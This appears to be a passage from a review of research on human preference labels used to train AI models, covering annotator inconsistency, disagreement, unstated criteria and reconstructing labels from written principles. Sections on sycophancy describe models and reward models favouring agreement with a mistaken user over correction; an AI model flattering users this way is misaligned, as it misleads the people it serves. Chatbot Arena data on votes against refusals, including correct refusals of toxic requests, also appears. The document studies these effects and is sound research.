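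inconsistency ratio = (variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings)

The ratio compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within one theme with how much they vary across the same number of randomly chosen prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on the theme more alike than random prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a company couldn't use background to screen out annotators with high ratios.

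The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. Those below it rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50.

In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only low-ratio annotators and for 11 prompts when they used only high-ratio annotators. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The published 18.6% may come from adding the two numbers, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but the researchers don't explain how they calculated it.

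A high ratio can come from careful judgment, so the ratio does not necessarily measure what its name suggests, though even 11.3% would be a lot if it did. For example, one annotator might rate every prompt about self-harm at around 90, while another gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second annotator's ratings vary far more within the theme and so produce the higher ratio, yet this annotator may be applying a clearer criterion. People who treat a whole topic as dangerous will also give higher harm ratings on average, which could explain the 13.2-point difference without any non-attitudes.

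Verdicts are also more likely to change because many of the prompts chosen for PluriHarms are borderline, so a small shift in the ratings can push them across the threshold of 50. A useful check would be to remove a random half of the annotators and count how many verdicts change. The current result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but not that the excluded people lacked opinions.

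### Inattention and noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, but they give no figures for the attention checks. The dependence on content is better supported, since far fewer people changed their ratings on the Goldman Sachs questions than on the security questions. But inattention can also depend on content, because a tired reader is more likely to make a mistake on a difficult prompt than an easy one. The researchers themselves attribute the four measurement artifacts to confusion or careless reading.

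When some labels are random, a reward model trained on many labels still learns which response people prefer, but it underestimates how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 90% of people with an opinion prefer response A, but 30% of all labels are coin flips. Response A then receives 78% of the labels (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%). It still wins however many labels are collected, but the difference in reward scores under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 points to 1.3.

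Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue in their reply. They point out that the less consistent annotators were also more lenient about harm, but that evidence depends on the questionable inconsistency ratio. The reactor prompts are a better example, because the difference in wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not have removed that shift.

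They also consider whether a more complex statistical model could account for the errors, such as one that gives each annotator a separate reliability. They agree that such models exist but think a single noise term would blur the important distinction between answers with no preference behind them, which should be dropped, and answers that depend on the wording, which still contain information if the wording stays fixed. The distinction is fair in principle, but their own 44 cases show how difficult it is to make. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

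### Why annotators disagree with each other

People can also disagree because they have clear but different reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such reasons in two datasets with several labels per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could mark a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers derived preferences from the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores and included the annotations that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement.

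Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone marked a tie or had only a slight preference. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator considered the first response significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better.

The researchers read a sample of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

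| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
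| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about which is better, for reasons that would not appear on a list of principles about harm and rights. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a reliable server and the other shows a command prompt and waits, and the instruction supports either reading.

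Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. If they are right, many labels that seem to follow no criterion follow one that isn't listed.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Two responses often differ in length, so a length difference on a disputed pair doesn't prove that length caused the dispute. The researchers would also need to know how often the same differences appear on pairs where everyone agreed. When three of them independently coded 50 new examples from each dataset, they didn't fully agree, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

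The amount of disagreement doesn't show how many labels are given without a clear criterion, because even small error rates produce many split votes. If four annotators each make an independent mistake on 10% of pairs, they will disagree on about 34% of pairs, even if they all have the same preferences. Pairs on which people strongly favor opposite responses are harder to explain as mistakes.

Li and colleagues found that some disagreement about harm follows stable differences between people. Participants who had more experience of toxic behavior online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated participants gave lower ones. But such differences are weak predictors of how someone will rate a particular prompt. Ten traits and values together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with their interactions included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

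Asking annotators for their reasons is more direct, and PRISM did this in a limited way. After each conversation, participants rated how important attributes such as good writing had been in their choice of model, and could mark an attribute as not applicable. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings closely matched how well participants thought the model had performed on the same attributes, except for safety. People may have chosen models for the qualities they noticed, or the match may be another halo effect.

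Participants' reasons for their choices were only weakly related to what they had called important in a survey before the conversations. For example, whether someone said in the survey that factual accuracy matters was a poor guide to whether they would later cite accuracy as the reason for a choice. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the task design may have weakened the link.

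## Which unstated criteria do the labels reflect?

Preference labels also reflect criteria that dataset instructions rarely mention. Annotators tend to choose responses that answer directly and use headings and lists, and in HH-RLHF they favor responses that match the user's own beliefs. Some preferences reverse between datasets, such as the one for jokes, which annotators favor on Chatbot Arena but not in HH-RLHF, where responses with jokes tend to lose. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show why people chose those responses. An experiment on tone comes closer to showing a cause. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in confidently worded responses, although the researchers found more errors in them.

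Researchers look for unstated criteria in two ways. They can list features in advance, meaning properties on which two responses may differ, such as length or politeness, and test how well these predict the labels. Or they can let an algorithm find recurring differences between responses and then check which of them predict the labels. A list made in advance only tests what researchers already suspect. An algorithm can turn up surprises, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. (As Clifford and colleagues note, this second approach is an alternative to having a language model propose written principles.)

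### Features chosen in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 23 features on the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 random pairs on each feature, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers coded each comparison like a principle vote (φ = +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither) and fitted this formula:

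P(A preferred to B) = σ(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)

Each weight α estimates the effect of one feature while the other 22 stay constant. A weight of 0.24, which is about the largest in the study, would raise A's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. Each effect is small, but the 23 features together correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in pairs held back for testing. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72%.

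Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether labelers preferred it, though not the single best in every version of the analysis. Labelers were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. They therefore favored both honesty and agreement with the user, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

In HH-RLHF, the crowdworker who wrote the prompt also chose the response, which makes the finding hard to interpret. A crowdworker who believes a myth may pick the response that repeats it because they enjoy the agreement, or because they think it is accurate. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe the evidence that human feedback strengthens this tendency as mostly observational.

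Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how ten types of error affect overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for these errors. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Like preference labels, these ratings combine many considerations into one judgment. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented the user's request, lowered it much less.

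Factual errors may have a low weight because people didn't notice them, rather than because they care little about facts. Checking a claim takes work, whereas refusals are obvious. Crowdworkers agreed less about which texts contained factual errors (AC1 = 0.64) than about which contained refusals (AC1 = 0.94). Harmful content had no measurable effect on the ratings, but it appeared in less than 1% of the texts, too few to show much about how people weigh harm.

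The weights also depend on what people have just been asked to do. When crowdworkers checked for errors before giving an overall rating, that rating correlated more strongly with almost every type of error.

### Features discovered from the data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method in which an algorithm finds the features in seven datasets.

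The first step finds recurring differences between responses. An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a difference, e, which contains information about how the two responses differ but which nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then converts e into 32 numbers, sets all but about four of them to zero, and tries to rebuild e from the rest:

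e → z (32 numbers, about four of them not zero) → reconstruction of e

Training makes the reconstruction as close to e as possible. The network can use only about four of its 32 numbers for each pair, so it reconstructs e best when each number stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. The network never receives the human labels, so these features describe how responses differ rather than which ones people prefer.

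In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, marking which response fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the network's values for that feature.

The third step brings in the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit:

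P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among responses of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. A change of +20 points could mean that responses win 60% of the time when they have more of the feature and 40% when they have less. Unlike the formula of Sharma and colleagues, this one includes only length and one other feature at a time, so the β values of two overlapping features can both reflect the same effect.

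Movva and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, Chatbot Arena, the Tulu 3 mixture, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt, which were meant to express diverse values. The table shows some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
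|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
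| | Avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests concrete steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The features capture much, but not all, of what can be predicted about the labels. Their average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features therefore improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as the reward model did.

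The results provide little evidence about whether the labels reflect accuracy. The researchers removed math, programming and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct.

A dataset can also show only preferences about qualities that differ between its responses. If both responses in every pair were equally honest, the labels could not show whether annotators value honesty. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses, which came from many models, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in topic and content.

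### Votes against refusals

On Chatbot Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects on votes conflict with safety. The largest effect is that voters penalize refusals. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values on this feature, the losing response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the winning one often contained unsafe content. Voters also preferred responses with sexual content. This preference persisted after the researchers removed all pairs with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused can't fully explain it.

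Some votes against refusals are probably reasonable. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a judge model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. At least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal, so the description "refuses user's request" must also cover milder cases, such as evasive answers. The average of −31 points doesn't separate the penalty for correct refusals from the penalty for unnecessary ones.

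HH-RLHF's labels show the opposite pattern, with a penalty for responses that engage with violent or illegal requests. The difference may come from the question annotators were asked as much as from the annotators themselves, since only Anthropic asked about harm.

To compare the datasets, the researchers had GPT-5-mini mark the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavored them. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the shared features. These reversals make it hard to claim that people in general prefer jokes or agreeableness.

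Only structured formatting and direct, relevant answers predicted wins consistently across datasets. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues had also found that format is a common source of disagreement between annotators.

### Why a correlation doesn't show the motive

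The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect a preference for relevance, which is part of helpfulness. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Someone who asks for a hotel may reject a paragraph on eco-friendly travel because it doesn't answer the question. The labels would then correlate with the topic even though the topic wasn't the motive. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

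Annotators' own explanations provide a partial check on the discovered features. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response, and the algorithm never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a judge model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The discovered features are clearly related to the reasons people give, but nearly 40% of explanations matched none of the active ones. People also often struggle to describe their own reasoning, so even a match doesn't prove that the feature caused the choice.

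Length has the same problem, because longer responses often contain more help. Suppose the longer response wins 70 of 100 pairs. In 50 of the 100 pairs, it also has more useful information, and it wins 45 times. In the other 50, the extra words add nothing, and it wins 25 times, as expected by chance. Someone who looked only at word counts would find a strong preference for length, although length itself had no effect. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves, which fits this explanation.

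A formula that includes both length and content can partly separate the two. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used such a formula for answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They measured how much of each response's content was missing from the other, along with three properties of the citations. One of these, citation diversity, is the entropy −Σ p log2 p, where p is the share of citations that go to each source. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, while four citations to the same paper give 0.

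The analysis used two datasets of human choices. SciArena has 12,249 pairs of responses from 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. ResearchQA has 169 usable pairs, all comparing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by members of a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. The table shows how much a response's chance of being chosen changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

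| Feature | SciArena (points) | ResearchQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer response | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More unique content | +4.2 | not significant |

The SciArena results suggest that people reward additional content rather than length, while the ResearchQA results suggest the opposite. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators, data collection and responses, and leave further investigation to others. ResearchQA's design may have inflated the effect of length. If one of its two models usually writes longer answers and people prefer that model for some other reason, the preference can appear in the formula as an effect of length. The SciArena analysis accounted for each model's general quality,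 which was possible because SciArena includes many models.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can separate the effect of length from that of helpfulness more reliably than a formula can. A researcher could write two new versions of a response, one padded with words that add no information and one with an extra useful step but no extra words. Annotators would then compare each version with the original.

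| New version | If people reward length | If people reward help |
|---|---|---|
| Padded, same information | The padded version wins | The padded version wins half the time or less |
| More useful, same length | Each version wins about half the time | The more useful version wins |

Hosking and colleagues used nearly this design to study tone. They instructed models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers who hadn't seen the instructions then checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

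| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in confident responses, where the researchers found the most, even though the crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' error rate rose from 12.5% for cautious responses to 24.6% for confident ones, but this could be due to chance because the percentages rest on few cases (they match 6 of 48, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57 responses). Even if the true error rates were the same, though, crowdworkers should not have reported three times as many errors in cautious responses as in confident ones, so confidence seems to have made errors harder to notice.

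The instructions changed more than tone. One model gave a recipe for sloe gin when asked without a tone instruction. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Cautious responses were also shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Cautious responses got the lowest quality ratings, but this could be because they were less useful, not because people dislike a cautious tone. For the same reason, the strong correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings (0.68) doesn't show that confidence itself raises ratings.

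This experiment used models from 2023. Later results from Movva and colleagues partly support its findings, since expressing uncertainty lowers a response's win rate in HH-RLHF and giving a definitive answer raises it on Reddit. In PRISM, though, where many conversations concern contested issues, annotators penalized definitive opinions. People may prefer confident answers to practical questions and balanced answers to political ones.

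Sharma and colleagues also tested whether crowdworkers prefer responses that agree with a mistaken user. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of responses, one correcting the user with an explanation and the other convincingly agreeing. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognize.

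These crowdworkers were judging responses to another person's misconception, so unless they shared it, they probably didn't choose the false response to hear their own views confirmed. More likely, they couldn't tell which response was right. The test was also hard, because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing responses for each misconception and used a reward model to select the most convincing.

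Part of the same experiment tested a reward model instead of people, and its scores depended heavily on whether a correction included an explanation. The model, which was used to train Claude 2, scored the false response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher only 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was probably a preference for a fuller answer.

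Hou and colleagues isolated single features more strictly, but they also tested only models. They altered a response's reference list and left its text unchanged, so any change in preference must have come from the references. Wrong years or scrambled titles made four judge models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the altered response. Human annotators also tended to disfavor responses with mismatched citations, but this is only a correlation, because those responses may have had other faults that the annotators noticed.

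### Which features depart from the stated criterion?

Most of these features can serve helpfulness and honesty or work against them, depending on the prompt. In defining sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues first measure whether a response endorses the user's stance, true or false, and then count the endorsement as a failure only when the stance is false. The same kind of distinction applies to other features.

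| Feature | Serves the criterion when | Departs from it when |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | The user is right | The user is wrong |
| Confident tone | The evidence is strong | The tone hides errors or doubt |
| Length | The extra text is useful | The extra text is padding |
| Headings and lists | They make the answer easier to use | They make a thin answer look thorough |
| Direct answer without a clarifying question | The request is clear | The model has to guess what the user wants |
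| Willingness to comply | The request is reasonable | The request is dangerous |

A correlation averages over both columns, so it can't show how many labels belong in each. The tone experiment gives the clearest evidence of a departure from the stated criteria, because it compared the errors people noticed with those the researchers found. The penalty for mismatched citations is more likely a way of applying the criterion, since a reader can't verify a claim whose source is missing from the list. Formatting is harder to classify, because an annotator who chooses a response with bullet points may find it easier to read, which is a judgment of helpfulness, or may take the bullet points as a sign of quality, which is not.

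Chatbot Arena gives voters no criteria, so votes against refusals don't depart from any stated criterion. Voters who pick a response with unsafe content may be accurately reporting which one they liked better. Their votes conflict with harmlessness, but developers and researchers apply that criterion to the data afterwards.

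## Can written principles reproduce human labels?

Written principles can reproduce some human labels. In tests published in 2026 on three preference datasets, a language model that applied a list of 30 principles predicted about 65% of labels it hadn't seen, where guessing would get 50%. When the researchers counted how many principles favored each response instead of letting the model weigh the principles, accuracy fell to 61%. Better wording made counting nearly as accurate as the model's weighing, but raised the model's accuracy by only one percentage point. Some of the remaining errors must come from disagreement among annotators, but no one has measured how much on these datasets.

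### From labels to a list of principles

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, starts from principles that people have written and has a language model judge responses by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start from labels and search for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible. The search has five steps:

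1. A language model reads one labeled pair at a time and proposes several principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings, because the first step produces many near-duplicates.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A judge model works out how each remaining principle votes on the training pairs, and the program compares the votes with the human labels.
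5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by matches minus mismatches and keeps the top n.

A model then uses the list of principles to choose a response in each held-out pair. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of these choices that match the human labels.

The ranking in step 5 favors broad principles over reliable ones. In a later check with GPT-4o-mini on 7,490 PRISM pairs, a principle favoring overly lengthy responses applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched the label on 57.7% of the pairs it applied to. A principle favoring numbered lists applied to 17.7% and matched on 71.6% of those. The first principle has about 1,120 more matches than mismatches and the second about 570, so the first ranks higher despite its lower match rate.

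The method can recover criteria that the model doesn't already hold. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's lists reproduced 86.7% of the labels. When they skipped the testing and picked principles at random, accuracy fell to 51.7%. (These lists were tested on the same 30 pairs that produced them.)

### AlpacaEval with normal and flipped labels

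The main test on human data used AlpacaEval, where four people had labeled each of 648 pairs of responses. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label, built lists of principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65, with six repetitions. GPT-4o did about as well with a list as it did when just asked to pick the better response, because its choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences.

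The researchers then flipped every label, so that the response people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without a list, GPT-4o matched 27% of the flipped labels. With a list built from flipped training labels, it matched 66%. In a larger run with 324 training and 324 test pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. Two Claude 3 models could follow the best list, but less well than GPT-4o.

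The flipped test shows that a short list of principles can make a capable model choose against its usual preferences. It is weaker evidence that the list contains the criteria behind the labels, because reversing the model's usual choices would match more of the flipped labels than using a list did. Without a list, the model matched 27% of the flipped labels, so reversing every choice would match 73%, more than the lists achieved. In the larger run, reversal would match 66%, compared with 61% with a list.

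Findeis and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the lists. A few principles opposed to the model's preferences may give it an "opposite persona" that also reverses its choices on pairs the principles don't cover. When they left duplicates in the lists, accuracy on the flipped labels rose from 66.4% to 70.0%. This is consistent with their explanation, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

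In a smaller experiment on HH-RLHF, the researchers built lists of principles from 100 helpfulness labels and from 100 harmlessness labels, then tested each list on 1,000 new pairs of both kinds. Each list improved on GPT-4o-mini without a list when tested on its own kind of label, but neither transferred well to the other kind. All the harmlessness lists included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness lists often mentioned a helpful tone and engagement with the user. The two kinds of label therefore differ in ways that a model can partly describe from 100 examples.

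### Thirty principles on three datasets

Clifford and colleagues tested the method with newer models and longer lists of principles. They used 520 training pairs from AlpacaEval and 800 each from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and held back 128, 400 and 400 pairs respectively for testing. Six models each built a list for each dataset, for 18 runs in total. The researchers filled each list one principle at a time, always adding the one that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs.

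They also built lists with a refined method, ICAI+, which tests candidate principles early on a small sample and discards the weak ones. The model rewrites mediocre principles after seeing examples where they fail and succeed. Many of the refined principles include exceptions, such as one that favors correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". By contrast, one of the principles from the basic method favors responses without unnecessary spacing.

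The table shows how single principles did on the test pairs. Each figure is an average over the 18 runs, with the lowest and highest run in parentheses.

| | Basic principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 17% (7% to 32%) | 50% (9% to 75%) |
| Agreement rate | 60% (51% to 67%) | 62% (53% to 71%) |

Refinement tripled coverage but hardly changed the agreement rate. On the training pairs, the basic principles matched 71% of the labels they covered, compared with 66% for the refined ones, but many of the basic principles covered too few pairs for their higher rate to mean much. In one AlpacaEval run, the median principle covered 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520, and the median agreement rate was 100%.

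The higher coverage also needs some caution, because the judge models had instructions to be decisive, to answer "None" only if a principle truly could not apply, and to pick the better overall fit when unsure. With a principle as broad as "accurate and complete information", a model's vote may differ little from its overall preference.

The researchers then combined the votes in several ways. A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the highest agreement rate in training. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of tests on the votes, and LightGBM combines many small trees. The table shows reconstruction accuracy on the test pairs, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points.

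| How the principles are combined | Basic principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model applies the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 67% and 66% for the model and the transparent methods with refined principles, slightly above the figures in its results table.)

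With refined principles, the model's accuracy varied by dataset, averaging 68% on AlpacaEval and PRISM but only 61% on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask about anything and vote without a stated criterion.

Thirty refined principles voting together matched the human label on 64.6% of pairs, little better than a typical one of them did on the pairs it covered. At 50% coverage, an average of 15 principles would vote on each pair. If each matched the label 62% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would match it 83% of the time. The lower actual figure means that the principles tend to fail on the same pairs. They may overlap too much, the judge model may misread those pairs, or the annotators may have made choices there that no general principle predicts.

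### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

A list names criteria but usually doesn't specify what to do when they conflict or when none applies. The ten invented pairs used earlier to explain the measures show how much this matters. There, two principles, Helpful and Safe, had conflicting votes on three pairs and no votes on two. Suppose a coin flip settles every pair that a rule leaves open:

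| Rule for combining Helpful and Safe | Labels predicted correctly, on average |
|---|---|
| Follow Safe, and use Helpful only if Safe has no vote | 7 of 10 |
| Take the majority | 6.5 of 10 |
| Follow Helpful, and use Safe only if Helpful has no vote | 6 of 10 |

All three rules use the same list and votes, but the first and last make opposite predictions on every conflict. Knowing the list is therefore not enough to tell which response it favors in a conflict.

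Clifford and colleagues measured this effect by comparing predictions from different ways of combining one list. With basic principles, the model applying the list and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of test pairs. With refined principles, they agreed on 78.4%. When the two methods disagree on a pair, exactly one of them matches the human label, so these figures and the accuracies determine how often each was right:

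| Outcome on the test pairs | Basic principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods match the label | 49% | 54% |
| Only the model matches it | 15% | 11% |
| Only the majority vote matches it | 11% | 10% |
| Neither matches it | 24% | 24% |

(The columns add up to 99% because of rounding.) Refinement made the outcome depend less on how the principles were combined, but it didn't change the share of labels that neither method could predict. About half of the labels followed from the list under both methods. For about another quarter, the prediction depended on a choice the list left open.

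A language model makes that choice without showing how. It can ignore a principle, give one more weight than another, or apply a standard that isn't on the list. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the list. One of their PRISM lists, which GPT-4o-mini proposed, makes this plausible. Its first ten principles include favoring more detailed cleaning steps and practical advice on managing cash flow, which can't determine the better response in many conversations about politics or religion. Yet GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0% of the test labels when it applied the list, compared with 60.8% for the majority vote.

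The study compares ways of applying principles but doesn't run the same models on the same pairs without a list, so it doesn't isolate how much the principles add. On AlpacaEval, the larger flipped-label run implies that GPT-4o without a list matched 66% of the original labels. With a list from Clifford and colleagues, it matched 64% using basic principles and 68% using refined ones. The later study used different test pairs, and only 128 of them, but the comparison gives little reason to think the lists added much on this dataset.

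Accuracy also doesn't identify which criteria the annotators used. DeepSeek v3.1 built a PRISM list that focuses on relationships, the user's concerns and staying in character. This list has almost nothing in common with GPT-4o-mini's but reached nearly the same accuracy (65.7%).

The results weakly suggest that labels depend on many small considerations added together, rather than on a strict ranking of principles. If annotators followed a strict ranking, the priority vote should do well, but it did slightly worse than the majority vote with both kinds of principle. However, the differences are within the margins of error, and the researchers had chosen the principles to suit a majority vote.

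One proposed mathematical explanation for the poor results of single decision trees is that a tree needs a separate endpoint for every combination of votes that it treats differently. To reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A strict ranking of 30 principles needs only 61. A tree small enough for a person to read will therefore resemble a ranking, even if counting votes fits the labels better.

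### How high could the accuracy go?

No method can predict every label when people disagree about the same pair, so 100% is the wrong standard. The best possible predictor would choose the response that most people prefer in each pair. If two randomly chosen annotators agree on a share A of pairs, the accuracy of that predictor lies between two limits:

A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

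OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate, the highest accuracy a predictor of individual labels can reach is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. It is 73% if everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the rest, because the predictor then gets all of the first group right and half of the second. It is 84% if, on every pair, 84% of people prefer the same response. Two people then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a predictor that always picks the majority's choice is right 84% of the time.

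An accuracy of 65% would be well below either limit, but the limit may differ across the three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues found that experts who read the answers carefully matched users' votes 73% to 83% of the time. The written principles matched about 60% of votes. Part of this gap probably arises because the experts judged easier pairs, in which GPT-4-Turbo always competed with a weaker model.

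AlpacaEval has four labels per pair, so anyone with the data could calculate its ceiling directly. PRISM's ceiling is harder to estimate because participants rated responses in their own conversations. It depends on how consistently one person would rate the same responses, and the repeated ratings discussed earlier suggest that people are far from perfectly consistent.

Reward models offer another comparison with written principles because they can use any pattern in the text, whether or not anyone can describe it. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on the same small amount of data and found that it did worse than a language model given a list of principles. They expect that a reward model trained on far more labels might do better than the lists.

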